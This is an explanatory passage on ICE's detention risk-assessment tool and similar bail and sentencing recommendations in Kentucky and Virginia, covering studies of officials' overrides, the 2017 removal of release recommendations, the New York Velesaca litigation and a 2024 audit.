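It is unclear how much of the fall came about this way, because the inspector general gave no similar breakdown of decisions for 2014. ICE officials credited the new scoring and decision rules. Supervisors may also have come to agree with the tool more often. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' dissent fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election, while a single version of the tool was in use. They suggest that staff were getting used to it. But ICE corrected the recommendation for expedited removal that year. Those cases had been the largest source of overrides, so the correction may account for some of the drop.

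### Dissent in 1.4 million cases

Koulish and Calvo had records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They asked whether staff objected more often when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety than a high risk, which they reasoned would mean staff were leaning towards punishment. They focused on version 2.3, in use around the 2012 election and through 2013, and version 6.3, in use from May 2015 until the 2016 election.

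A simple comparison of the two dissent rates would be misleading, because people with low and high ratings differ in other ways that affect dissent. Koulish and Calvo therefore used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often use to study pay gaps between groups. It splits the gap as follows:

D_low − D_high = (x_low − x_high) × b_high + (b_low − b_high) × x_low

D is the dissent rate, x is the average of a case characteristic, such as the share with high flight risk, and b is how strongly dissent is associated with that characteristic. With several characteristics, the products are added together, along with any difference in the baseline rate. The term before the plus sign is the part of the gap due to case mix, which would remain if staff responded to low-rated cases as they do to high-rated ones. The term after it is the unexplained part, where staff dissent at different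 rates in similar cases.

In an invented example, officers dissent in 10% of cases where a person is rated a high risk to public safety but not a high flight risk, and in 30% where both risks are high. A fifth of the people rated a high risk to public safety are also a high flight risk, so the overall dissent rate for this group is 14%. Among people rated a low risk to public safety, officers dissent in 12% of cases without a high flight risk and 42% of cases with one. Three-fifths of this group are a high flight risk, so its overall rate is 30%, a gap of 16 points. High flight risk is 40 percentage points more common in the low-rated group, and it raises dissent by 20 points in the high-rated group, so the difference in flight risk accounts for 8 points of the gap. The other 8 are unexplained, with 2 coming from the low-rated group's higher baseline and 6 from officers' stronger reaction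 to flight risk in that group.

The real results were these (the gaps come from unrounded rates):

| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dissent, low public-safety risk | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent, high public-safety risk | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Due to case mix | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Koulish and Calvo call the unexplained part "punitive bias". It made up about a third of the gap in the earlier version and just over half in the later one, though they caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

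They also found that under version 6.3, officers' overall dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring rules stayed the same. Part of the increase came from ICE assessing more people who combined high flight risk with low public-safety risk. But the unexplained part of the gap also grew as the election approached, as it had in 2012.

On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump. Over the 44 days around the announcement, officers dissented in 26% of the 5,060 cases that the tool rated as low public-safety risk. The rate was 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday.

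With an average of about 115 such cases a day, jumps of that size are too large to be chance, but they could have causes other than the endorsement. Trump and Hillary Clinton held their first debate on the same Monday evening, and a large group of similar arrests could push up dissent for a day or two. Koulish and Calvo's statistical model of these weeks also estimates low-risk dissent at 7.4%, compared with 26% in their daily counts, and they don't explain the difference. The jumps on these two days are good reason to suspect that politics affected decisions, but they can't show by how much.

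### Is the unexplained part punitive bias?

Koulish and Calvo's model includes the flight-risk rating, the number and kinds of cases in the office, the office itself and how close the election was. It does not include the person's offence, their criminal record or whether they were subject to mandatory detention, so any effects of these that the model doesn't capture are part of the unexplained remainder. All three could affect how often staff dissent from the tool's recommendation, and they probably differ between people rated low and people rated high.

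Staff may also know things that the tool does not score. A restraining order without a criminal charge added nothing to the public-safety score, so ICE told officers to mention it to the supervisor. An officer who recommended detention for that reason would be doing what ICE had asked, but would still add to the "punitive bias" in the results. But the tool also left out reasons for leniency, such as having arrived as a child, so if officers were only filling in missing facts, one might expect them to object to more than 1.7% of the high ratings.

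Officers may also override the tool because they fear releasing the wrong person. An officer can accept the tool's estimate of risk and still reject its recommendation. If she thinks a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a needless detention, she should detain anyone with more than about a 9% chance of absconding or offending. If she thinks it is thirty times as bad, the threshold drops to about 3%. Her employer and the public may push her towards the higher ratio, because they see her wrongful releases but not her needless detentions. When the inspector general examined the tool again in 2024, HSToday listed among the main findings that ICE had released 328 people with a high public-safety risk against the tool's recommendation.

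Koulish and Calvo include this fear in their idea of punitive bias, so it doesn't contradict their account, but it does make "punitive bias" a poor label. The distinction between fear and a desire to punish matters because an agency could ease the fear by taking responsibility for releases that follow the tool, but that would do little about officers who want to punish.

The growth of the unexplained part from 4.7 to 9.9 points is also hard to interpret because the study counts dissent without recording its direction. In 2013 the tool marked discretionary cases with high public-safety risk as eligible for bond, and many supervisors dissented by refusing it. These harsher overrides raised dissent in high-risk cases, which narrowed the gap with low-risk cases and made staff look less punitive. By 2015 ICE had changed the recommendation for these people to "without bond", so severe officers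 had little left to object to. Dissent fell by 16 points in high-risk cases and 12 in low-risk cases, so the gap widened even though officers were objecting less often to both. ICE's edits to the tool could have produced much of this change without any officer becoming harsher.

The evidence from timing is stronger. The rules did not change in the months before the 2016 election. Neither missing facts nor a steady fear of wrongful release would explain why dissent rose so sharply in two days. Only a sudden change in the cases could explain the rise, and the model has too few measures of case mix to rule one out.

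In the published version of their study, Koulish and Calvo conclude that larger gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring. ICE's own memo supports this for 2014, at least on criminal records. The evidence for 2015 is weaker, because ICE attributed that year's edits to the president's new priorities. Both sets of edits made the tool harsher towards people with criminal records, and according to Evans and Koulish in *Punishing with Impunity*, ICE eventually detained nearly every migrant without bond.

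### The case for editing the tool

There are good reasons to change a tool that experienced staff keep rejecting. The original scores rested on the designers' untested judgement, which did not obviously deserve more respect than that of supervisors who dealt with these cases every day. Supervisors had also been right about expedited removal. Steinhart's standard for juvenile detention is that a system needs repair if harsher overrides exceed 25%. ICE's system needed repair by that standard, because supervisors had detained a third of the people whom the tool recommended releasing.

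Matching the tool to supervisors' decisions can also make those decisions more consistent. Each supervisor's decisions reflect views that most supervisors share, but also noise, such as the effects of a bad morning or an office tradition. A formula based on the average decision keeps the shared views and removes much of the noise, so two people with the same record would get the same recommendation in Baltimore and in Phoenix. Consistency was one of ICE's main goals for the tool, so moving its recommendations towards typical decisions made some sense.

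Some of the edits made the tool more lenient. By the end of 2013, supervisors had released 6,159 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The 2014 rules recommended release for more people with strong ties and no criminal record. They also let supervisors decide about vulnerable people who had returned after a deportation, unless their public-safety risk was high. The tool had previously recommended detaining all of these people without bond.

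But a formula that copies the average supervisor also copies any mistake that most supervisors make, and counts it as part of a person's risk. The summary screen showed supervisors that a man was a medium risk to public safety, but not that he had been rated low until January or that ICE had raised his rating because supervisors tended to detain people like him. ICE also continued to let field offices apply their own rules on bond, which made decisions less consistent than they could have been.

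ICE could have tested at least some of the changes before making them. By the end of 2013 it had released 19,586 people after an assessment, including 6,159 released against the tool's recommendation. If those 6,159 had attended their hearings about as reliably as the people the tool rated low, that would have supported the more lenient changes. The harsher changes were harder to check because supervisors had detained most of the people they affected. But some people with drug charges or drunk-driving records had been released on bond or under supervision. Before raising the rating of everyone like them, ICE could have checked how many absconded or were arrested.

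## What happened after ICE removed the release recommendation

In February 2017, a month after Donald Trump took office, the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, told immigration officers to treat all violations of immigration law alike, regardless of a person's criminal record. ICE began arresting more people whom its tool rated as low risk, and for a few months the tool continued to recommend release for many of them. On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the software. After that, the tool could recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor, but could not recommend release.

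### New York before and after the change

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined records from ICE's New York City field office. Among people with a low public-safety risk, staff disagreed with the tool in about 15% of cases in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The figure dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped making the recommendations that staff had been rejecting.

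Koulish and Evans argue that this dissent led ICE to remove the recommendation. Their explanation is plausible because ICE had already edited the tool to suit its staff in 2014. But Kelly's instructions could have caused both the dissent and the removal, in which case ICE might have removed the recommendation even if nobody had objected to it.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the office's records and gave them to David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who analysed them for a lawsuit. In *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), he counted 20,433 decisions between January 2013 and September 2019. The table covers only people rated low for both flight risk and public safety. The two rows for 2017 come from subtracting the figures for earlier years from his total up to 5 June.

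| Period | People | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond | Share detained without bond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 66 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 116 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 94 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 66 | 58% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 123 | 79% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 85 | 96% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 158 | 97% |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 96% |

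ICE detained 465 of 874 low-risk people (53%) without bond up to 5 June 2017, and 310 of 322 (96%) afterwards. Koulish and Evans write that the rate reached 100% in 2018 and 2019, but their table shows about 96% for both years.

The rate had already reached 79% in the five months before ICE edited the tool, so the change was less sudden than a comparison of 53% with 96% makes it look. In those months the tool recommended releasing 148 people with two low ratings, and supervisors released only 31, so they rejected at least 117 of the recommendations (79%). In 2016 they had rejected at least 35 of 82 (43%). Dissent therefore rose partly because ICE was arresting more low-risk people and partly because supervisors had become less willing to release them.

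Across all risk levels, most of the fall in releases came between 2014 and 2015. The New York office released 26% of people in 2014 and 6% in 2015, the year ICE rebuilt the flight-risk score and stopped recommending bond. In 2017 it released 42 of 1,003 people (4.2%) up to 5 June and 29 of 1,966 (1.5%) in the rest of the year. Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. The yearly figures only partly support that, because the office was already releasing few people by June 2017.

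By 2018 the ratings made almost no difference to the outcome. In 2013, according to Koulish and Evans, the office detained 44% of people with two low ratings without bond and 76% of those with two high ratings. In 2018 the figures were 96% and 99%. Having a special vulnerability slightly reduced a person's chance of being detained without bond, but the office still detained about 85% of vulnerable people this way in 2019.

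### Measuring the effect of the software

To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new administration, Hausman later compared ICE's decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017. The method is called regression discontinuity in time. It fits one trend line to the release rate before the change and another to the rate after it, and then measures the gap between the two lines on the date of the change:

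effect = release rate on 5 June by the later trend − release rate on 5 June by the earlier trend

Suppose releases had fallen steadily from 20% to 10% over the ten months before the edit, and from 10% to zero over the ten months after it. The average would drop from 15% before the edit to 5% after it, but the estimated effect would be zero because the two trend lines would meet at 10% on 5 June. A gradual change, such as the growing number of low-risk arrests, therefore doesn't count as an effect of the software.

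Hausman found that the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5% when ICE removed the recommendation. Removing it is the best explanation for such an abrupt drop, though the estimate would be wrong if something else had changed on the same day, such as an order to field offices to stop releasing people.

ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scoring and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and afterwards the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman says he cannot separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations, so the fall from 10% to 5% is the combined effect of all the changes. Some of the fall may have come from people the tool would once have referred to a supervisor but now recommended detaining.

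Officers followed recommendations to detain at nearly the same rate as before, but releases could still halve if the tool recommended detention for many more people. In an invented example, the tool recommends detention for 70 people out of 100 before the edit. Officers release 2% of those 70 and 29% of the other 30, or about 10 people in all. After the edit, the tool recommends detention for 92 people. Officers release 3% of those 92 and still release 29% of the other eight, or about five people in all.

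Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's recommendation, which offset some of the increase in officers' dissent.

### Deference to the tool or obedience to the agency

Hausman suggests that lower-level officials may barely adjust their reliance on a tool when its recommendations change. Automation bias could explain this. Staff may also have understood, partly from the software, that ICE wanted more detention, and acted accordingly.

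Hausman reports that before the edit, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected its recommendations to detain. They were therefore not simply trusting the tool. He knows of no study of bail in which judges so rarely overrode a recommendation to detain. Judges do not need a supervisor's approval to release someone, and Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

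The New York referrals are harder still to explain as automation bias. After June 2017 the tool did not recommend detention for most people with two low ratings. In 2018 and 2019 it referred 206 of the 233 people with those ratings to a supervisor. The office released or set bond for only eight of the 233, so supervisors must have detained at least 198 of the 206 without a recommendation to do so. In Baltimore in 2013, supervisors had detained 57% of the people referred to them.

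Press coverage often confused the tool's recommendations with supervisors' final decisions. The Intercept reported that the algorithm had recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards, but those figures are for the final decisions. The NYCLU likewise wrote in *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* that the program now recommended detention for everyone.

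Supervisors' greater readiness to overrule officers also looks more like a result of policy than of trust in the tool. After the edit, the tool also recommended detention for people it would earlier have referred to a supervisor. These people were presumably lower-risk on average, so supervisors judging risk case by case should have accepted more of the officers' releases. However, the new flight-risk scores may have made some of these people look riskier to supervisors.

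Kelly had given his instructions in February, but releases fell abruptly in June, when the software changed, so obedience alone doesn't explain the timing. The recommendation must have mattered, even if staff didn't believe it. Only overrides needed a written reason. After the edit, supervisors no longer had to justify detaining a low-risk person, and where the tool now recommended detention, they had to justify release instead. An officer who feared blame for a bad release would also have felt safer once the official record recommended detention.

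Most of this evidence suggests that staff were obeying the agency. They followed the tool when it recommended what the agency wanted and often ignored it otherwise. Changing the software still made a difference, probably because it made detention easier to order and release harder to defend.

### The New York lawsuits

ICE did not announce the June 2017 change. A year later, a spokesman confirmed to Reuters that the agency had removed the release recommendation and said that staff could override the tool. In July 2018, Austin quoted the spokesman's statement in a records request for the ratings, recommendation and final decision in every New York case (Austin, 2018, *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*). ICE released the data only after the NYCLU sued.

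In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, used the data to bring a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that the New York office had a secret policy of releasing nobody, although the law and ICE's own regulations required it to consider each person individually. ICE accepted that such a policy would be unlawful but denied having one. A senior official in the office testified that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges.

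In his opinion in the same case, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein explained why he didn't believe ICE. The agency had not shown that the share of people with criminal records rose around 2017, and other evidence pointed to more arrests of people without records. Mandatory detention could not account for the figures either. By Hausman's count, the office refused release in 1,854 cases in 2018 that it had not marked as mandatory.

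ICE also argued that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors. It did so for people with two low ratings, but across the whole office referrals fell from 22% of cases in 2016 to 11% in 2019. Hellerstein replied that more referrals would not explain why releases had collapsed. If anything, the argument helped the plaintiffs, because a supervisor who detains almost everyone the tool refers cannot say that the software recommended detention.

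The case depended on the overall pattern because ICE could defend some individual decisions. José Velesaca, the first named plaintiff, had pleaded guilty to drunk driving twice, and an immigration judge had also refused him bond. But according to the complaint, about 40% of detained people won release on bond at their hearings.

On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the office not to apply stricter release practices than those it had used before 6 June 2017, but he did not specify which earlier practices he meant. In 2013 and 2014 the office had released or set bond for about 40% of people. In the first five months of 2017 it had done so for 4.4%, so it could have gone back to its practice of May 2017 and still detained nearly everyone. The two sides soon disputed what the injunction required.

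ICE and the plaintiffs settled in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required individual decisions within 48 hours of arrest and banned any blanket policy against release. Officers had to complete a worksheet for each person and note their main reasons. ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers the worksheets monthly and data from the risk tool quarterly. ICE admitted no wrongdoing and remained free to change the tool. The terms applied for three years, only in New York, and only to people in discretionary custody who had not yet had a bond hearing.

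The settlement also required ICE to tell its New York officers that the tool had only two outputs, detention and referral, and that it was "not the final decisionmaker". Release and bond were always available in discretionary cases, even though the tool could not recommend them. This instruction described the tool in 2022, so ICE had apparently not restored bond recommendations, despite what its spokesman had told Vice in 2018.

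The instruction and the worksheets had no visible effect on releases, though they might have increased them if officers had been detaining people mainly because they trusted the tool. Between March 2022 and February 2025, Newsday reports, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%. In the last 14 months of that period, it released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to a motion by the plaintiffs' lawyers summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025).

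Joe Biden was president for nearly all of those three years, so obedience to Trump's wishes cannot be the whole explanation either. The office may have kept a practice that no one above it effectively stopped. Its managers also had little to fear from the worksheets. The worksheets could serve as evidence of a pattern, but the settlement did not allow anyone to challenge an individual decision in that court.

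City Limits reports that on 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The order gives people a right to real consideration but not to any particular result. An office that filled in every worksheet carefully and still detained almost everyone would be difficult to catch without the kind of statistics that exposed the original practice.

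### An audit of lenient overrides

The New York plaintiffs complained that ICE released too few people, but the DHS inspector general criticised the agency for releasing some people without good reasons. His office published a second audit of the tool in June 2024. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* gives the main findings.

ICE did not assess 33% of the people it detained in the 2023 fiscal year (79,977 of 244,376), down from 43% in 2022. New York and Newark assessed everyone, while Houston assessed 31% and Denver 25%. Officers in Houston told the auditors that each field office could "do things their way". Completing the assessment evidently doesn't guarantee that officers will use it to decide, since New York assessed everyone in a period when it released almost nobody.

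Over the two years, ICE released 11,754 (3.5%) of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. The auditors checked a sample of 266 of these releases and found that 190 (71%) were not sufficiently explained. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about 8,400 of the 11,754 releases.

The missing reasons are a failing, but they do not show that the releases were mistakes. Only 328 of the 11,754 people had a high public-safety rating, while 11,608 had a high flight-risk rating. Many of these releases may have followed ICE's original policy of supervising such people rather than detaining them. A high flight-risk rating was also weak evidence that someone would abscond if ICE was still using its 2015 scoring, which relied mainly on recent entry.

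Earlier researchers had mostly criticised overrides that were harsher than the tool's recommendation. By 2022 an auditor could no longer find any, because the tool's only recommendation was detention without bond, and a supervisor cannot be harsher than that. Every override was therefore lenient. If the tool referred a case to a supervisor without a recommendation, a decision to detain did not count as an override. Any audit that looks for departures from such a tool will find only unexplained leniency, however many people the agency detains unnecessarily.

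The auditors also found that the office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE had not given the job to anyone else. No office was therefore in charge of how staff used the tool when ICE made the June 2017 edit, which Hausman estimates halved releases.

The inspector general recommended that ICE assign an office to oversee the tool and write a formal policy on when to use it and how to justify overrides. ICE agreed to both and aimed to finish by November 2024. The policy recommendation is now closed, which indicates that ICE satisfied the inspector general, but the recommendation to assign an office remains open.

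### What mandatory detention leaves to decide

ICE was still using the tool when the inspector general examined it, and a new policy on its use suggests that the agency meant to keep it. The audit's figures end in September 2023, so they do not show how many people ICE assesses now. Since then, the government has changed its reading of the law, which has left fewer cases in which an assessment could matter.

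In mid-2025 the Trump administration declared that ICE must detain, without access to bond, anyone who had entered the country without inspection, no matter how long they had lived in the United States (NYCLU, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory Detention Policy*). Many of these people had previously been in discretionary custody.

If ICE has programmed the tool to reflect the new policy, it will recommend detention for all of them, and supervisors will have no real choice. Discretion would remain mainly for people who entered lawfully, then lost their right to stay, for example by overstaying a visa, and have no conviction that makes detention mandatory. In New York, the policy would also take many people out of the *Velesaca* settlement, which covers only discretionary custody.

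The courts disagreed about whether the policy was lawful. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits accepted the government's arguments. On 28 April 2026, in *Cunha v. Freden*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected the policy. Law & Crime reports that the judges found the government's arguments unpersuasive and declined to follow the other two circuits. They added that even if the government's reading of the law were plausible, they would reject it to avoid serious constitutional questions about detaining millions of people without bond.

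After that ruling, a man who crossed the border unlawfully ten years ago and has no criminal record was again eligible for release in New York. In Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, his detention was mandatory regardless of his ratings. But even in New York, the tool can only recommend detaining him or refer him to a supervisor, unless ICE has changed it since 2022.

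## Judges who overrode recommendations for leniency in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature added a release recommendation to the state's bail system, six years before ICE removed one from its own tool. The number of people in custody had risen sharply over the previous decade, and the legislature wanted judges to release more of those awaiting trial. Virginia had already given its judges a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. Like most officials at ICE, the typical judge in each state leaned toward the harsher option, rejecting the lenient recommendation more than half the time.

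### Kentucky's 2011 law

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed each arrested person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard about the person and the alleged offence and decided in a few minutes whether to require money bail.

The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist for predicting whether someone would miss court or be arrested again. Most of its points were for criminal history, such as an earlier missed hearing or another pending case. The seriousness of the charge, a verified address and a means of support also counted. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the points.

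Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which pretrial officers had previously been free to leave out of their calls to judges. It also recommended release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those rated high risk.

A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason. In practice, a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). This was much weaker than the written reason and supervisor's approval that Steinhart wanted for juvenile detention. "Flight risk" is also close to what the checklist had just measured, so a judge could satisfy the law without naming any fact that the score had missed.

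The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, rather than below 14. Kentucky set its cutoff to change judges' decisions, whereas ICE edited its tool in 2014 to match its supervisors' decisions more closely.

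Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the law, used records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. More than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled the presumption of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time.

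The use of money bail can change much more than the number of people released, because many people pay their bail. Suppose the law leads judges to drop money bail for 15 people out of 100, and nine of the 15 would have paid it. Those nine keep their money, but only six more people leave jail. If judges also set higher bail for some of the others, the increase in releases is even smaller.

### The recommendation and the score beneath it

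The law required judges to hear the risk level and also set out how they should respond to it, so simply comparing decisions before and after June 2011 can't show which of the two affected decisions. Albright tried to separate the two effects using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

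Albright first compared people at low or moderate risk, who gained a recommendation for leniency, with people at high risk, who did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% in the first group, an increase of about half, and hardly changed in the second. This implies that judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly 54% of the cases where it applied. The two-thirds figure may be higher partly because it describes the median judge and partly because Albright's data end two years after the law, before judges had finished returning to their earlier practices.

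Some of the 15 points could have come from judges who were hearing risk levels for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been hearing them, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, people just below the boundary were 7.9 points more likely to be released without money bail than people just above it. After the law, they were 9.9 points more likely. If hearing the label affected judges the same way in both periods, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

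At the boundary between moderate and high risk, both the label and the recommendation change. There the gap grew from 6.5 points before the law to 12.7 after it. The growth of 6.2 points combines the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the label in the 20% of cases where judges had not been hearing it:

effect of recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of label

According to Albright's figures, the effect of the label was between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the effect of the recommendation was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges granted release without money bail in only 16% of cases just above the boundary, so the recommendation increased that rate by 30 to 40%.

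The 80% is a rough estimate, since Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. A simpler test supports her conclusion. Some people arrested for misdemeanours had a score of zero, with no convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. Judges could tell that these people were low-risk without any label, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

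Kentucky provides clearer evidence than ICE that a recommendation itself affects decisions, because Hausman could not isolate that effect at ICE. Albright also cites earlier research showing that sentencing guideline recommendations affected sentences even when officials' arithmetic errors had made the recommendations too high or too low.

### Cover for the judge

Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision even if it tells the judge nothing new about the defendant, because it changes how much blame the judge risks. Judges, like ICE's officers, can expect blame for a bad release. If the judge was following a recommendation, some of that blame goes to whoever wrote it, which in Kentucky was the legislature.

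In her model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

The left side is the judge's expected loss from releasing the person without bail, and the right side is the expected loss from setting bail. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct if released and would have a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge set bail. If the judge loses 8 units from the blame for a bad release and 1 unit from a detention, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets bail. If the recommendation halves the blame but doesn't change the estimated risk, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant without bail.

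Albright notes that judges in New York City have routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Officials can also be blamed for decisions that depart from a risk assessment. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail had been inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

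Some statistical evidence also suggests that exposure to blame affects judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election are much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returns to normal soon afterwards. This is consistent with judges risking blame if they are more lenient than the tool when voters are watching. It doesn't show whether a lenient recommendation protects a judge who follows it.

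Albright's results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as cover, but other explanations also fit. Judges can learn what the legislature wants from a recommendation written into a statute, and some may follow it out of respect for the law. Having to give a reason, even a two-word one, also makes overriding slightly more work than agreeing. Albright's more recent abstract refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would include all of these explanations.

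Judges' freedom to refuse the recommendations limited their effect. Kentucky later introduced a programme that released eligible low-level arrestees automatically. In a separate paper, Albright (2025) found that this programme raised release without bail by 50 percentage points, more than tripling the earlier rate. This is much larger than the 15-point effect in the 2011 study, but the comparison is loose because the two groups of people were different.

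### Differences between counties and within a judge's decisions

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the 2011 law benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, for two separate reasons.

Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents responded more strongly to the law. This alone would widen the racial gap across the state, even if every judge treated Black and white defendants identically. In a hypothetical example, judges in two counties release 30% of defendants without money bail before the law. After the law, the rate rises to 60% for everyone in the first county, which has 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, and to 40% for everyone in the second, which has 500 of each.

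| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released without money bail, first county | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| Released without money bail, second county | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Both counties | 740 of 1,400 (53%) | 260 of 600 (43%) |

The statewide gap goes from nothing to about 10 points, although neither county has one.

The other reason is that, in Albright's comparison of cases decided by the same judge, judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. The label is vague enough to allow this, since it covers scores from 6 to 13 and nobody told the judges what chance of misconduct it stood for. Higher scores among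 Black defendants within that range would not explain the disparity, because Albright found it among defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

The two findings call for different remedies. Requiring each judge to treat defendants alike would not reduce the gap between counties, and persuading reluctant counties to follow the law would leave some of the disparity within each judge's decisions. The gap between counties may also explain why Stevenson, who measured detention rather than the type of bail, found no effect on racial disparities once she allowed for trends that differed by region.

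Judges in New York City have been similarly inconsistent. A study by the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) found that from 2021 to 2023 the city's tool recommended release without conditions such as bail in 88% of cases, with little difference by race. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that judges often did not follow these recommendations, and that how closely they followed them varied with the defendant's race.

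### When a judge knows more than the score

Kentucky judges sometimes had good reasons to override the recommendation. The checklist counted earlier convictions and missed hearings, but the officer on the phone also described the alleged incident to the judge. Suppose a man with a low score has been arrested for hitting his girlfriend and has told the police that he will go back to her flat as soon as they release him. The checklist does not count the threat. A judge who sets bail or orders him held is using information that any sensible person would want to use, and the law allowed overrides in cases like his.

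But such facts probably account for a minority of the overrides. The checklist would have to be very poor to miss something serious in more than half of the cases. It seems more likely that many judges disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept. They had set money bail for most low- and moderate-risk defendants before the recommendations began, and they continued to do so afterward.

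Albright's figures give another reason for doubt. Judges were more lenient towards people who scored 0 than towards people who scored 5, so they could recognise the lowest risks. But they granted release without money bail at similar rates for scores between 6 and 13, although someone with 13 points had many more risk factors than someone with 6. Albright suggests that once a defendant had several risk factors, the decision became too complicated for judges to tell a low moderate score from a high one. Whatever else judges were responding to in these cases, they missed differences in risk that the checklist had recorded.

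Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation. Some variation is expected because a judge in Louisville hears different cases from one in a rural county. But if overrides depended mainly on unusual facts about defendants, judges with similar caseloads should override at similar rates. The law increased leniency overall, but unevenly, so a defendant's chances still depended heavily on which judge made the decision.

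This kind of variation became a constitutional problem in Texas. A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, which includes Houston, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. The Fifth Circuit upheld the ruling that the county's bail system violated due process, because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Judges would have been in a stronger position if they could have given a convincing reason for each departure.

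### Virginia's recommendations against prison

Virginia judges use the Nonviolent Risk Assessment when sentencing people convicted of offences such as theft, fraud and drug crimes for whom the state's guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. The tool adds up points for the offence, the person's record and characteristics such as age. If the total is below a cutoff, it recommends diversion (a sentence such as probation or treatment instead of incarceration), which the judge is free to refuse.

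Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the state adopted the tool. They also compared people who scored just above and just below the cutoff, much as Hausman compared ICE's decisions just before and after its tool changed.

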